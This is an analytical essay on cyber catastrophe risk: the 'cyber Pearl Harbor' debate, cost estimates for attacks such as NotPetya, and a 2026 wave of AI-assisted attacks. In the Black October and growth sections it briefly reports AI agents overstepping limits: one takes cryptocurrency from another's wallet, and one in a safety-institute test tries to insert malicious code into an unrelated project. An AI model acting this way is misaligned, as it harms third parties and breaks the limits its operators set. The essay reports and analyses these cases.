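| November 2026 | More than 50 leaders | Constant, highly disruptive attacks | May 2028 | Open |
| November 2026 | Bridgewater | An economically destabilising attack (one in three) | November 2027 | Open |

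Even when a forecast has a deadline, someone has to decide which events count. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, several airlines and JPMorgan Chase, and commentators began to talk of an "AI Pearl Harbor". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are Tech Outages a Warning of an AI Pearl Harbor?* (2026), Adam Segal, who directs the council's programme on digital policy, attributes many of the outages to companies rushing to patch flaws. Someone checking the forecast carelessly could easily count a failed software update as an attack. The leaders' prediction is also fairly safe, because an attack can be "highly disruptive" and still fall well short of a catastrophe.

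Only Bridgewater's forecast gives a probability. One quiet year wouldn't refute it. But if Bridgewater gave the same odds every year and those odds were right, the chance of five quiet years in a row would be 13%, and the chance of ten would be less than 2%. By then it would be reasonable to conclude that the odds had been too high.

### What the critics object to

In *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, Lawson and Middleton (2019) examined how people used the metaphor in the American debate from 1991 until just before Russia's cyber operations against the 2016 presidential election. For those 25 years, speakers nearly always used it to mean an attack on critical infrastructure with catastrophic physical effects. Government officials did the most to spread the idea. They were often vague about who would attack and often offered no evidence, but the news media repeated their claims uncritically.

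This is good evidence about the debate but weaker evidence about the risk. Officials may have had classified reasons for concern, and a claim made without evidence can still be true. The study does make it hard to treat the number of warnings as evidence, because a hundred warnings may contain little more information than a few if journalists repeated officials and officials repeated one another.

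Some critics think the phrase has persisted because of money. John Robb, an author and former special operations pilot, told The Christian Science Monitor that "digital Pearl Harbor" was "just a funding term". *Analogical Reasoning and Cyber Security* (Betz and Stevens, 2013) cites earlier scholars who found that people used such analogies to make calls for action seem more urgent. In *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998), the writer George Smith noted that a main author of a Pentagon advisory report recommending $580 million for computer security research was an executive at a company that sold computer security.

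Smith also criticized the claim, repeated hundreds of times in newspapers and magazines, that hackers broke into Pentagon computers 250,000 times in 1995. The Pentagon had received about 500 reports of intrusions. Its analysts believed that only 0.2% of intrusions were ever reported, so they multiplied the number of reports by 500. At a reporting rate of 2%, the same method would have given 25,000.

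Another objection is that the scenario writers assume the public will panic. In part of Eligible Receiver, the planners imagined sending out an internet message that the 911 emergency line had failed, and assumed every reader would call 911 and overload it. Smith replied that people were more likely to learn of a real failure from television, that internet users were used to hoaxes, and that many people in inner cities weren't online. Not all of this still holds, because television and internet access have changed so much since 1998, but he was right that the planners had assumed the most important step, the public's reaction.

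The critics' most serious charge is that fear of a spectacular attack distracts from more common harms. In an article for C4ISRNET, a defence news site, Lawson and Middleton argue that this happened before the Russian operations of 2016, which looked nothing like an attack on the power grid. They quote James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who said the US had built "a cyber Maginot Line that our opponents easily move around". An article from the Center for Inquiry (2006) similarly claims that in fiscal year 2000, not long before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI-staffed centre responsible for both terrorism and cyberattacks used all the extra money Congress had earmarked against terrorism to hire agents for hacker cases.

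How much harm these warnings do depends on which precautions they lead people to take. Removing default passwords from a waterworks protects it against both thieves and hostile states, but preparing for a national blackout would not stop someone from leaking a political party's emails.

People have also come to use the label "cyber Pearl Harbor" more loosely. The Cato Institute notes that commentators applied it to the theft of files from the US Office of Personnel Management, which came to light in 2015, and to the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. Sidney Powell, a lawyer who had worked for President Trump, used it for a conspiracy theory about voting machines. Neither breach destroyed infrastructure or killed people, so anyone who says that a cyber Pearl Harbor has already happened is probably using the phrase in this looser sense.

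### Are AI companies repeating the old script?

In October 2026, Lawson argued that AI companies were repeating the American cybersecurity debate of the past thirty years. He was responding to Curi's report that the companies were rehearsing for the aftermath of a catastrophe. The recurring warning, as he describes it, is that catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only in the aftermath, unless fear of the scenario leads it to act sooner. Journalists then treat the worry of serious people as evidence that the threat is real.

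Lawson traces the "day after" idea to a 1983 television film about nuclear war watched by 100 million Americans, and to the RAND exercises that borrowed its title. He accepts that contingency planning is useful and that some war games are rigorous. But he objects that a company can also use a scenario as marketing, and that the audience here is Congress. Curi's reporting on the companies' planning supports him on that point, but OpenAI has denied treating its scenarios as inevitable.

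The comparison is also weakened by a difference in incentives. Officials in the 1990s wanted money to defend against other people's weapons, but the AI companies are warning about harm from their own products, which could bring them lawsuits and tighter regulation. The companies may also benefit, since calling a product dangerously capable advertises its capability, and large companies sometimes welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Whatever the companies' motives, Lawson would need evidence about what AI lets attackers do, rather than how people talk about it, to show that the forecasts are wrong.

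### Could the warnings have been right anyway?

One reply to the critics is that the warnings worked. Eligible Receiver shocked the Pentagon, and according to Martelle it led directly to a joint task force for network defence in December 1998 and eventually to US Cyber Command. In *Bye bye, cyber Pearl Harbor*, Kallberg (2021) says such an attack was probably a real concern in the 1990s, when designers of industrial control systems gave little thought to security. He argues that two decades of investment in defences, backups and trained staff have made the idea outdated.

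The first half of this reply, that warnings led to defences, holds up well against the historical record. Showing that the defences prevented a catastrophe is much harder. If they did, places that neglected them should have fared much worse. Some sectors and countries spent far less than others, so the comparison is possible, but attackers may also have had less interest in them. The early years count somewhat against the reply. In 2003, Lewis told a conference that there had been more than 1,800 international terrorist attacks since he first saw the phrase in 1995, but no comparable headlines about cyberterrorism, according to Government Executive's *Computer security officials discount chances of 'digital Pearl Harbor'* (2003). Defences were poor in those years, though there was also less for an attacker to disrupt.

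Another possibility is that adversaries could have attacked but chose not to. Kallberg points out that a state with a devastating exploit would save it for a moment when it served some larger aim. But he doesn't think this explains the whole record. Criminals, vandals and many governments probe American networks all the time, and if a single weakness could bring down the country, someone with no reason to wait would probably have found it and used it. This is a good argument against a simple weakness that many people could exploit, but a weaker one against an attack that only a few states could carry out, because those states have the most reason to wait.

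It is difficult to tell in peacetime whether a state is unable to attack or is choosing not to, and it is easier to tell in wartime. Iran's poor results in 2026 are evidence that it lacked the means, but they are weak evidence about China.

The reply with the most physical evidence concerns China. Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that the US says works for the Chinese government. An essay from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, *We Aren't Clashing into a Cyber Pearl Harbor*, says investigators found the group inside water treatment facilities, power grids and transport systems. The intruders used the networks' own administrative tools, which made them hard to distinguish from legitimate staff. China denies responsibility, and its national virus response centre has called Volt Typhoon a false-flag operation by the US and its allies.

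Investigators have established that intruders got in, but their purpose is disputed. The Stanford essay claims there is no way to tell spying from preparation for an attack, because the tools are the same. This seems too strong, since the choice of target is also evidence. A water treatment plant holds few secrets that a foreign government would want, so spying is a weaker explanation there than at a defence ministry, and preparation seems more likely. Even so, gaining access completes only the middle steps of the blackout sequence in the previous section.

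People sometimes point to neglected warnings in other fields that came true. Lewis told The Christian Science Monitor that there had been plenty of warning before Pearl Harbor itself but commanders did little about it. In 2004, American emergency planners rehearsed for a hurricane that would flood New Orleans, and Katrina flooded the city the next year. Epidemiologists spent years warning of a pandemic before Covid-19.

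These cases show that a long wait doesn't disprove a warning, but they are a biased sample, because people remember the neglected warnings that came true and forget most of the others. A researcher could test the argument by collecting every prominent warning of disaster from, say, the 1990s and counting how many have come true. The comparison with cyberattacks is also imperfect, because hurricanes had flooded New Orleans before and pandemics had killed millions. Those forecasters therefore had a base rate, which nobody has for a cyberattack that causes $100 billion in damage.

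### A cyber Sarajevo

The Stanford essay proposes replacing the Pearl Harbor analogy with Sarajevo, where the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 set off a war that few people wanted. In a "cyber Sarajevo", a small incident escalates by accident. Suppose a power company discovers foreign hackers in its network. They may be spies who went too far, or criminals using a government's tools. Finding out takes days or weeks, but the news spreads within hours. Politicians demand retaliation and call on allies for help. The accused government denies everything, its own public believes the denial, and each side sees its next step as self-defence.

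Alliances could widen such a conflict. NATO has said that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, its mutual defence clause. When hackers attacked Estonia in 2007, NATO members couldn't agree whether this counted as an armed attack. The essay recommends that allies wait 72 hours before invoking collective defence, so that a multinational team can establish the facts, and rehearse their response to an ambiguous incident every year. It also calls for specific rules, such as a ban on unauthorised movement from a utility's office network into the systems that run its equipment.

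Accidental escalation doesn't require an enemy willing to risk war with the US, but the record so far counts against it too. Neither the cyberattacks on Estonia nor the SolarWinds operation led to a war, although Senator Richard Durbin called the latter "virtually a declaration of war". The essay calls a serious cyber crisis "virtually certain" but sets no deadline for it. It also predicts that an outraged public will force leaders into rash decisions, which is close to the assumption about panic that critics found in the Pearl Harbor stories.

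Estimates of the harm from cyberattacks also depend on whether they include indirect effects. In a cyber Sarajevo, where an intrusion starts a war, bombs and missiles would do nearly all the damage, and the intrusion itself might do almost none. Someone who counts only direct effects would leave out the damage from the war.

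## How much damage have the largest cyber disruptions done?

The most expensive cyber disruption with a reasonably well-supported cost estimate is NotPetya, a worm that Russia released in June 2017. It did roughly $10 billion in damage, about a tenth of what would count as a catastrophe. Several later events cost between $1 billion and $6 billion. One of the largest of these was an accident on 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world.

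The costs in the table come from very different kinds of sources. Halstead and Righetti estimated the damage from the two worms of 2017, and Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud outages, estimated the CrowdStrike losses. *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* (Hinton, 2026) collects three more figures. The one for Change Healthcare, a medical payments processor, comes from the results of its owner, UnitedHealth Group. The consultancy Anderson Economic Group produced the figure for CDK Global, which supplies software to car dealers, and the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades cyber events, produced the one for Jaguar Land Rover. The largest loss of 2026 was a theft from Binance, the biggest cryptocurrency exchange. *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds* (Martin, 2026) describes how the thieves moved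 the money in about 20 minutes, and *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) gives the net loss.

| Event | Cause | Reach | Duration | Cost | Source of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, May 2017 | North Korean worm | Over 230,000 computers | A researcher halted most of it after seven hours | $1–4 billion | Halstead and Righetti |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Russian worm | About 660,000 computers, three-quarters of them in Ukraine | Spread in hours; big firms needed weeks to recover | About $10 billion | Halstead and Righetti |
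| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | Ransomware | Medical claims and payments across the US | Weeks to months | $3.1 billion | UnitedHealth's results |
| CDK Global, June 2024 | Ransomware | About 15,000 US car dealers | About two weeks | $1.02 billion | Anderson Economic Group |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty update | About 8.5 million computers | Hours to days | $5.4 billion | Parametrix |
| Jaguar Land Rover, September 2025 | Cyberattack | Over 5,000 British organisations | Production stopped for about five weeks | £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) | Cyber Monitoring Centre |
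| Binance, October 2026 | Theft, probably by North Korea | One exchange | 20 minutes; withdrawals stopped for about two days | $6.3 billion stolen, about $3.8 billion net | Binance; Roberts |

Ranking these events by cost is risky because the figures measure different things. Parametrix's figure for the CrowdStrike update covers only the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, so the worldwide cost was higher. The Change Healthcare figure covers one company's losses, while the Jaguar Land Rover figure covers a whole country's. The Binance theft transferred assets from the exchange to the thieves, whereas the Jaguar Land Rover attack prevented cars from being built.

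### How to estimate the cost of an attack

The simplest way to estimate the damage is to add up the losses that victims report. Listed companies have to tell investors about large losses, so lost sales and repair bills show up in their accounts. But the $3.1 billion that UnitedHealth reported leaves out the losses of hospitals and doctors who went unpaid for weeks. Those losses are hard to measure because most of the money arrived eventually. UnitedHealth lent the hospitals and doctors roughly $9 billion in the meantime, and counting those loans as damage would nearly quadruple the total.

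Another method scales up insurance claims to estimate total losses. If insurers pay out $1 billion and cover a tenth of the losses, the total is $10 billion, but if they cover a fifth, it is $5 billion. The covered share is hard to know. Hinton explains that claims leave out uninsured costs and anything below the deductible, are capped by policy limits, and keep changing for years during investigations and lawsuits. The drug company Merck and the food company Mondelez spent years fighting insurers over whether NotPetya fell under the exclusion for acts of war.

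The loss from a cyberattack can be far larger than most insurance claims. In a study of almost 70,000 claims, only 2.5% of those from large companies exceeded $22 million, yet Change Healthcare lost about 140 times that amount. Cyberwrite, which made this comparison, sells loss estimates to insurers. It deliberately chose severe cases, so the gap is probably much smaller for an ordinary attack.

Economists can also look beyond the victim, either by comparing its suppliers and customers with similar firms that had no connection to it, or by estimating the output lost in a stoppage. Both approaches require an estimate of what would have happened without the disruption. If a car factory makes up for lost weeks with overtime, buyers still get their cars, but later, so counting the full value of the missing production exaggerates the loss.

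Estimates of the damage from WannaCry vary widely. One study put its cost to English hospitals at £5.9 million. The Department of Health's figure for the health service was £92 million, most of it for restoring computer systems. Halstead and Righetti calculate that these two figures would imply global damage of $4.4 billion and $68 billion if the world economy had suffered in proportion to the health service. Using other assumptions, their best guess from the hospital study is about $1 billion, but they have little confidence in it. They get their upper limit of $4 billion by assuming that each infection cost about $17,000, as much as a NotPetya infection. That is probably too high, because NotPetya, unlike WannaCry, wiped whole disks.

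### Where NotPetya's $10 billion comes from

The usual figure comes from Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, and nobody has published a calculation to support it. Halstead and Righetti searched the academic literature and found only one study that explains how it reached its estimate, *Pirates without Borders* (2023), by Matteo Crosignani and co-authors.

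Crosignani and his co-authors identified eight companies that the worm had hit directly, including Merck, FedEx and the shipping company Maersk, and added up their reported losses, which came to $1.8 billion. They then compared the profits of 233 customers and 320 suppliers of these companies with those of unconnected firms of similar size in the same industry and country. Suppliers did about as well as the comparison firms. Customers' profits before interest and tax fell by 1.3 percentage points as a share of assets, which the researchers conservatively converted into $7.3 billion. The total is $9.1 billion, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 prices, and four-fifths of it fell on customers that the worm may never have infected.

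This estimate could be too high. The study doesn't subtract the revenue that rivals gained, for example when customers moved their cargo from Maersk to another shipping company. If some of the comparison firms picked up business this way, the gap between the two groups would exaggerate the harm further. Some of the reported losses were also only delays, such as €35 million in sales that the skincare company Beiersdorf made a quarter late.

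But the study excludes Ukraine and Russia, along with government agencies, hospitals and many unlisted companies. Halstead and Righetti made a rough correction for Ukraine, which had three-quarters of the infections but much lower incomes than most other affected countries. This raised the total to about $17 billion.

Halstead and Righetti also estimated the worldwide cost by a different method. Ukraine's finance minister had said that NotPetya cost the country 0.5% of its GDP, or about $560 million. Dividing that by 500,000 infections gives about $1,100 per computer. They scaled this cost up for richer countries in proportion to income per person, multiplying it by 17 for Germany, for example. The worldwide total came to only $2.6 billion. They are right to trust this estimate less, since the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such figures "rather arbitrary calculations" in the same article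 that quoted the minister.

The estimates therefore run from $2.6 billion to $17 billion, and $10 billion is a reasonable round number in between. The academic figure leaves out Ukraine, which had most of the infections, so its closeness to Bossert's figure is weaker confirmation than it seems. A dollar total also understates much of the harm to Ukraine, because people there had less money to lose. According to one official, the worm wiped a tenth of all computers in the country.

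### Were the early worms worse?

Tom Johansmeyer, an insurance researcher, lists 21 cyber catastrophes since 1998 that each cost at least $800 million and affected many companies. By his figures, NotPetya ranks far below the email worms SoBig (2003) and MyDoom (2004), which cost $65 billion and $67 billion.

Those numbers are probably far too high. Johansmeyer warns that many came from popular media and company blogs, with almost no information about method. Where sources disagree, he takes the highest estimate, partly to show that cyber risk is lower than many people think even on generous figures. This suits his argument, since lower damage would only strengthen it, but it makes his figures a poor guide to the typical cost of an attack. The differences between estimates can be huge. At a single congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. One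 of his sources puts the damage from the Melissa worm of 1999 at more than $1 billion, while the figure in its author's plea agreement is more than $80 million.

Many of the largest early damage estimates came from mi2g, a security firm that critics accused of inflating its figures to attract attention and customers. Halstead and Righetti checked these figures against an annual survey of American organisations. mi2g's estimate of damage from major attacks rose 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while losses in the survey rose 1.6-fold. If mi2g's 1999 figure was right and the survey's trend was accurate, major attacks in 2003 cost $4 billion, not the $120 billion mi2g estimated. Halstead and Righetti wouldn't be surprised if the estimates from before 2005 were at least ten times too high. If they were, SoBig and MyDoom each cost less than $7 billion, and NotPetya was the most costly attack.

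### What happened in Black October?

The evidence that AI was involved is strong for some of the incidents in Black October and close to guesswork for others.

The evidence of AI use is strongest for the attacks on South Korean finance. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) gives the regulator's count as of 14 October. Shinhan Bank alone had about 25,000 affected customers, while KB Kookmin Bank had 119 and Hana Bank 89, according to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026). Investigators found traces of the hacking tool ARTEX. The security company CrowdStrike identified the models that the attacker had used with it as DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, running in separate sessions of Claude Code, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026).

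These thefts took data, such as names, incomes and loan limits, but customers reacted as if their money might be stolen next. Demand deposits at the five largest banks fell 3%, from 675.5 trillion won on 30 September to 655.4 trillion on 11 October, according to *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026). The customers still had the money, so this wasn't a loss, and balances can also shift after the end of a quarter. But a larger withdrawal could turn a modest data breach into a financial crisis.

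Another hacker used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites, starting on 25 September. Forlini (2026) reports in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that the agents got into about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins. The AI models cost the hacker about $5,000, or about $50 per breach. An attack on the coding platform OpenCode in mid-October affected 1.4% of its users, some of whom lost up to $1,700. These cases are good evidence that AI has made intrusion cheap, but neither caused damage close to that in the table above.

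The only people known to have used AI in connection with the two PHP flaws were the researchers who found them. Governments in Europe took websites offline on 21 October, days before the US cybersecurity agency confirmed any attacks using the flaws. Such precautions cost money, so a flaw can do damage before anyone exploits it.

The largest loss, the Binance theft, has the weakest link to AI. Roberts found no evidence that AI agents carried it out, but he thinks its speed and the spread of the money over thousands of wallets suggest that the thieves used AI to improve their methods. That is possible, but North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, and ordinary scripts can move money quickly. Binance at first suspected a single engineer's laptop. It later described a months-long intrusion in which a tampered download, a fake recruitment process and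 Binance's own AI tools helped the attackers reach its engineers' devices, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). Binance had replaced 98% of the affected assets by 31 October.

Some of the other incidents did no measurable damage. Lake describes an OpenAI agent that took cryptocurrency from someone else's wallet to pay a fee, but the coins were on a test network and had little real value. An attack on French supermarkets did have physical effects, forcing them to shut down refrigerators (AFP, *French supermarket chains say cyberattack forced refrigerator shutdown*, 2026).

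By the end of October, there were more victims than some security firms could help. Guy Segal, who runs the Israeli firm Sygnia, told Reuters that his firm turned away as many victims on 29 October as in the first half of the year. He also said that one American company agreed to pay a ransomware gang, but the gang replied that it was too busy to take the payment. Companies that can't get help stay offline longer, which adds to the damage.

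### Are attacks growing exponentially?

In *Current Efforts Aren't Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus*, Attar and Habib (2026), two analysts at the hedge fund Bridgewater, claim that both the number of cyber incidents and the share attributed to AI have "skyrocketed". They collected incidents from public disclosures, media coverage and company filings, then adjusted the numbers for the usual reporting delays.

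A count like this rises when attacks become more common, but also when victims disclose more of them or journalists take more interest. The name "Black October" gave reporters a reason to cover breaches they might have ignored a year earlier. Some of the incidents Lake includes happened before October, such as a July test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an unrelated software project. First reports can also be wrong. Anthropic initially said that one of its models had got around a paywall to reach election data in Georgia, then confirmed that the model had used the state's public data hub.

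Adjusting for delays can make the problem worse. Suppose only half of a month's incidents used to come to light within two weeks, so an analyst doubles the latest count to include the rest. If alarmed victims now disclose 80% of incidents that quickly, the doubled count is 60% too high. The error falls on the most recent month, so it makes the curve bend upwards.

Security firms' own records are a useful check because their clients call them whether or not the public ever hears of the breach. The Reuters survey of 16 companies gives these changes for October, or for the weeks around it in the case of Wiz:

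| Company | What it counted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Regular customers' calls for response teams | Five times as many |
| Wiz | Requests to investigate suspected breaches | Three times as many |
| Sygnia | Cyberattacks | Three times as many as in October 2025 |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than twice the 2026 average |
| Kroll, LevelBlue, Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 72%, 60% and 27% on October 2025 |
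| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Incidents or critical cases | Up about two-thirds |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41% on October 2025; severe incidents level |
| Sophos, Huntress | Incidents | Flat on October 2025 |

More disclosure can't explain most of this rise, so it is real, but it is probably smaller than the top rows suggest. Two of the three largest increases are in calls and requests, which go up when customers are nervous, and a victim that Sygnia turns away may call three other firms and appear in all their figures. Most of the companies that counted incidents saw rises of between about a quarter and three-quarters. Growth of 41% a year is exponential if it continues, but attacks would take two years to double.

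Rapid7's count of severe incidents, which stayed flat, may be the most important figure in the table for judging the risk of catastrophe. If AI mainly multiplies minor break-ins, expected losses rise but the risk of extreme losses changes little. But one firm's clients are a small sample, and Sophos billed 23% more hours for the same number of incidents, which suggests each one took more work.

Attar and Habib have better evidence that attackers are exploiting more flaws, and doing so sooner. The number of zero-days in use has roughly doubled since the first open models with strong hacking skills came out, and the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation has fallen from a month to 11 days. They took the zero-day count from the US cybersecurity agency's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, so it depends less on whether victims go public. But the damage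 has not necessarily doubled as well.

### Did Black October cost billions of dollars a day?

Mark (2026), in *Black October is causing billions in damages per PER DAY*, counts 129 incidents in ten days, 21 of them bad enough to rank among the biggest of a normal year. The number of incidents is believable because Hackmageddon's *October 2026 Cyber Attacks Statistics* (2026) lists 438 for the whole month, or about 14 a day, close to Mark's 13.

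The cost is much harder to believe. At $2 billion a day, the lowest figure that counts as "billions", ten days would cost $20 billion, which is twice the cost of NotPetya and nearly as much as all the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2025. Binance accounts for $6.3 billion at most. Unless the 108 smaller incidents added a lot, the other 20 severe ones would have to average almost $700 million to make up the rest. A few hundred million dollars a day is easier to defend, and most of that would be the theft from Binance.

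The most precise loss figures for October concern cryptocurrency, because anyone can follow transfers on a public blockchain. Monthly totals mostly depend on whether a giant theft happened, since the ten largest attacks caused 92% of the year's losses. InternetUA's *Збитки від хакерських атак у жовтні сягнули $6,48 млрд* (2026) cites the blockchain security firm PeckShield, which counted $6.48 billion in losses in October, up 745% from $766 million in September. Excluding Binance, October's losses were under $200 million, about three-quarters lower than September's.

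### Hurricanes, earthquakes and the pandemic

Natural disasters have done far more damage than cyberattacks. Hurricane Katrina cost about $125 billion in 2005, or around $200 billion in today's money, about 16 times the cost of NotPetya. Even at Johansmeyer's figure of $67 billion, MyDoom would have cost only a third as much. The earthquake and tsunami that struck Japan in 2011 did about $210 billion in direct damage and left more than 18,000 people dead or missing. In early 2022, the International Monetary Fund expected Covid-19 to cost the world almost $14 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024, about a thousand times the cost of NotPetya.

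These comparisons are rough, since Katrina's total is mostly wrecked property, NotPetya's is mostly lost business, and Covid's is mostly the difference between actual output and earlier forecasts. But no plausible correction would close the gap, which is partly due to physical damage. Jaguar Land Rover's factories were still standing after a cyberattack stopped production for five weeks, whereas people in New Orleans spent years rebuilding their homes after Katrina.

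The gap doesn't set an upper limit on the damage a cyberattack could do. Both worms of 2017 could have done much more damage with small changes to their code, and large cyber disruptions have existed for less than thirty years. A rare disaster can also far exceed the previous record. Before Katrina, the most expensive American hurricane was Andrew in 1992, and Katrina cost more than three times as much after adjusting for inflation. A cyberattack that exceeded NotPetya by the same ratio would cost about $40 billion. A $100 billion attack would cost about eight times as much as NotPetya.

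## Why have scholars argued that cyberattacks are limited as weapons?

Most critics of the "cyber Pearl Harbor" objected to how people talked about the threat, but several political scientists have asked what an attacker could achieve. They were responding to writers such as John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, who announced in 1993 that "Cyberwar is coming!", and to later scholars who expected speed, global reach and anonymity to make hacking a decisive weapon. The sceptics concluded that cyberattacks are a poor tool for governments trying to gain something. Their case is strong for calculating governments but much weaker for criminals, reckless attackers and accidents.

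### Is a cyberattack an act of war?

In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012), Thomas Rid took his definition of war from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz. Under that definition, an act of war must be violent, serve as a means to an end, and have a political aim. Rid argued that no cyberattack had ever met all three conditions and that none was likely to.

Stone, in *Cyber War Will Take Place* (2013), objected that Rid had not properly separated force, violence and lethality. For example, few people would deny that an air force commits an act of war when it bombs an empty factory at night, even if nobody dies. Rid replied in *More Attacks Less Violence* (2013) that violence through code is always indirect, because an attacker who wants to hurt people first has to turn some computer-controlled machine into a weapon.

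Cyberattacks could be important even if they don't meet Rid's definition of war. Erik Gartzke, who is also a sceptic, pointed out in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that hacking could make war obsolete without being war itself, if it did the same job. A cyberattack could also be catastrophic without being war. For example, a criminal's worm that did $100 billion in damage would be neither violent nor political.

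### What would the attacker gain?

Gartzke thinks people who warn of cyberwar pay too much attention to what attackers could do and too little to why they would do it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The ability to hurt people is a poor guide to who will do it. Any driver waiting at a crossing could kill the pedestrians in front of the car, but almost none do, because they would gain nothing.
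2. States gain from force in two ways. They can seize and hold something, or they can change an opponent's behaviour by threatening more harm.
3. Hackers can't occupy territory, and victims can usually repair the damage quickly. The balance of power therefore stays the same unless soldiers, ships or aircraft exploit the disruption.
4. Cyberattacks are also hard to threaten. A target has little reason to believe a vague threat, while a specific one shows the target which flaw to fix. Stealth aircraft make better threats, because knowing about them doesn't make them much easier to stop.
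5. A weak state that attacks a strong one exposes itself to retaliation by other means.

He concludes that cyberattacks mostly help countries that are already strong, and that they work best alongside conventional forces, as when Russia invaded Georgia in 2008. He imagines that the Japanese planes at Pearl Harbor had carried bombs that disabled ships for only days or weeks. Japan would have started a war with the United States and gained almost nothing from the surprise, unless it could follow up with an invasion.

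The real attack on Pearl Harbor complicates Gartzke's argument. He calls the raid a "prodigious failure" in grand strategic terms, because Japan overestimated the damage it could do and underestimated how angry Americans would be. But Japan still attacked, so an attack being pointless offers limited protection against a government that doesn't realise it is.

Temporary damage can also be very expensive. Van der Merwe associates $100 billion in damage with a blackout that lasts only a week. Gartzke accepts that shutting down power grids or airports could be tremendously costly, but argues that it wouldn't shift the balance of power. This argument gives governments a reason not to attack, but it doesn't limit the losses if one does.

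The fourth premise doesn't constrain ransomware gangs, which do the damage first and then sell the means of undoing it, so they don't have to reveal a weakness before anyone will pay. Gartzke doubts that hacking would suit terrorists, since power cuts and frozen bank accounts make people angry rather than terrified. He also notes that aggression becomes endemic when attackers value harming people for its own sake. His examples are vampires and zombies, but the same would be true of an apocalyptic cult.

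Gartzke predicts that there will be no cyber Pearl Harbor unless a foreign power believes it can stand up to the American military. That was a remote possibility in 2013. It is less remote in a war over Taiwan, where temporary damage could be enough because China might only need to delay American forces for a few weeks.

### What Stuxnet required

Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, is the standard example of code that breaks machinery. Lindsay (2013) used it in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* to test three popular claims: that the internet favours weak states over strong ones, that attack is becoming easier than defence, and that anonymity undermines deterrence.

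Lindsay found that the evidence was against all three claims. The apparent attackers, the United States or Israel, were much stronger than Iran. Building the weapon was so complex that attack looked harder, and defence more feasible, than people had assumed. To damage the centrifuges, the attackers had to know how that plant worked, get their code into it, and make the machines fail without the operators understanding why. Lindsay also argued that cyberattacks are most attractive when deterrence is working, presumably because governments afraid to start an open war look for something milder.

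Stuxnet alone can't establish a general rule, though, and it was unusually demanding because it had to be both precise and secret. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed, or hitting the wrong plant, can skip much of the work. Lindsay has since changed his view of the case, and says in the description of a talk at the Hertie School that Stuxnet is better seen as part of two decades of covert campaigns than as a single act that shows the dangers or limits of cyberwar.

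Kello (2013) took the opposite side in *The Meaning of the Cyber Revolution*, arguing that cyberweapons expand the range of harm possible between peace and war. The 2017 NotPetya attack fits that description because it did enormous damage without starting a war.

### Speed, intensity and control

Lennart Maschmeyer makes the most developed version of the sceptical case in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). He compares hackers to undercover agents, because both secretly exploit weaknesses in a system that someone else designed, and both usually fail if the victim discovers them in time. A hacker has to find a weakness, exploit it unnoticed, gain control of the system, and keep that control until the attack has taken effect.

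Maschmeyer judges an operation by three qualities. Speed is the time from the start of preparation to the effect. Intensity combines how badly each target suffers with how many targets there are. Control covers both the hacked system and the consequences of manipulating it. He argues that improving one of these tends to worsen the other two:

- **More speed** leaves less time to study the target, so the attacker makes more mistakes and can't do as much harm.
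- **More intensity** requires access to more systems or more sensitive ones, which takes longer and increases the risk that somebody notices.
- **More control** requires longer preparation and usually a smaller attack, to avoid hitting the wrong victims.

Larger cyberattacks are harder to keep secret. Suppose each utility has an independent 2% chance of noticing an intruder before the day of the attack. An attacker inside one utility will probably stay hidden, but if the attacker is inside 50, there is a 64% chance that at least one utility notices and can warn the others.

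An attacker can improve two of the three qualities (speed, intensity and control) together, but each gain reduces the third. Stuxnet combined intensity with considerable control, and it took five years to develop. It still spread far beyond Natanz, apparently by accident, and an antivirus company in Belarus discovered it. Maschmeyer concludes that most operations will be too slow, too weak or too unreliable to achieve much. The exceptions are "unicorn" cases in which the hackers are both exceptionally skilled and lucky.

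### Five Russian operations in Ukraine

Maschmeyer tested the theory on five operations against Ukraine, the last four of which he attributes to Sandworm, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence. He chose Ukraine because conditions there favoured the attackers. They knew the language, Russian spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions, and many factories used Russian technology. If hacking brought little benefit there, it would be unlikely to bring much elsewhere.

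| Operation | Preparation | Effect | How it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2–3 months | Disabled computers four days before a presidential election | Staff restored them from backups within about 20 hours |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | About 230,000 people lost power | Staff switched to manual control and restored it within six hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv lost power | The hackers entered the wrong addresses; power returned in 75 minutes |
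| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Wiped an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine | Spread to 65 countries, including Russia, and led to US sanctions |
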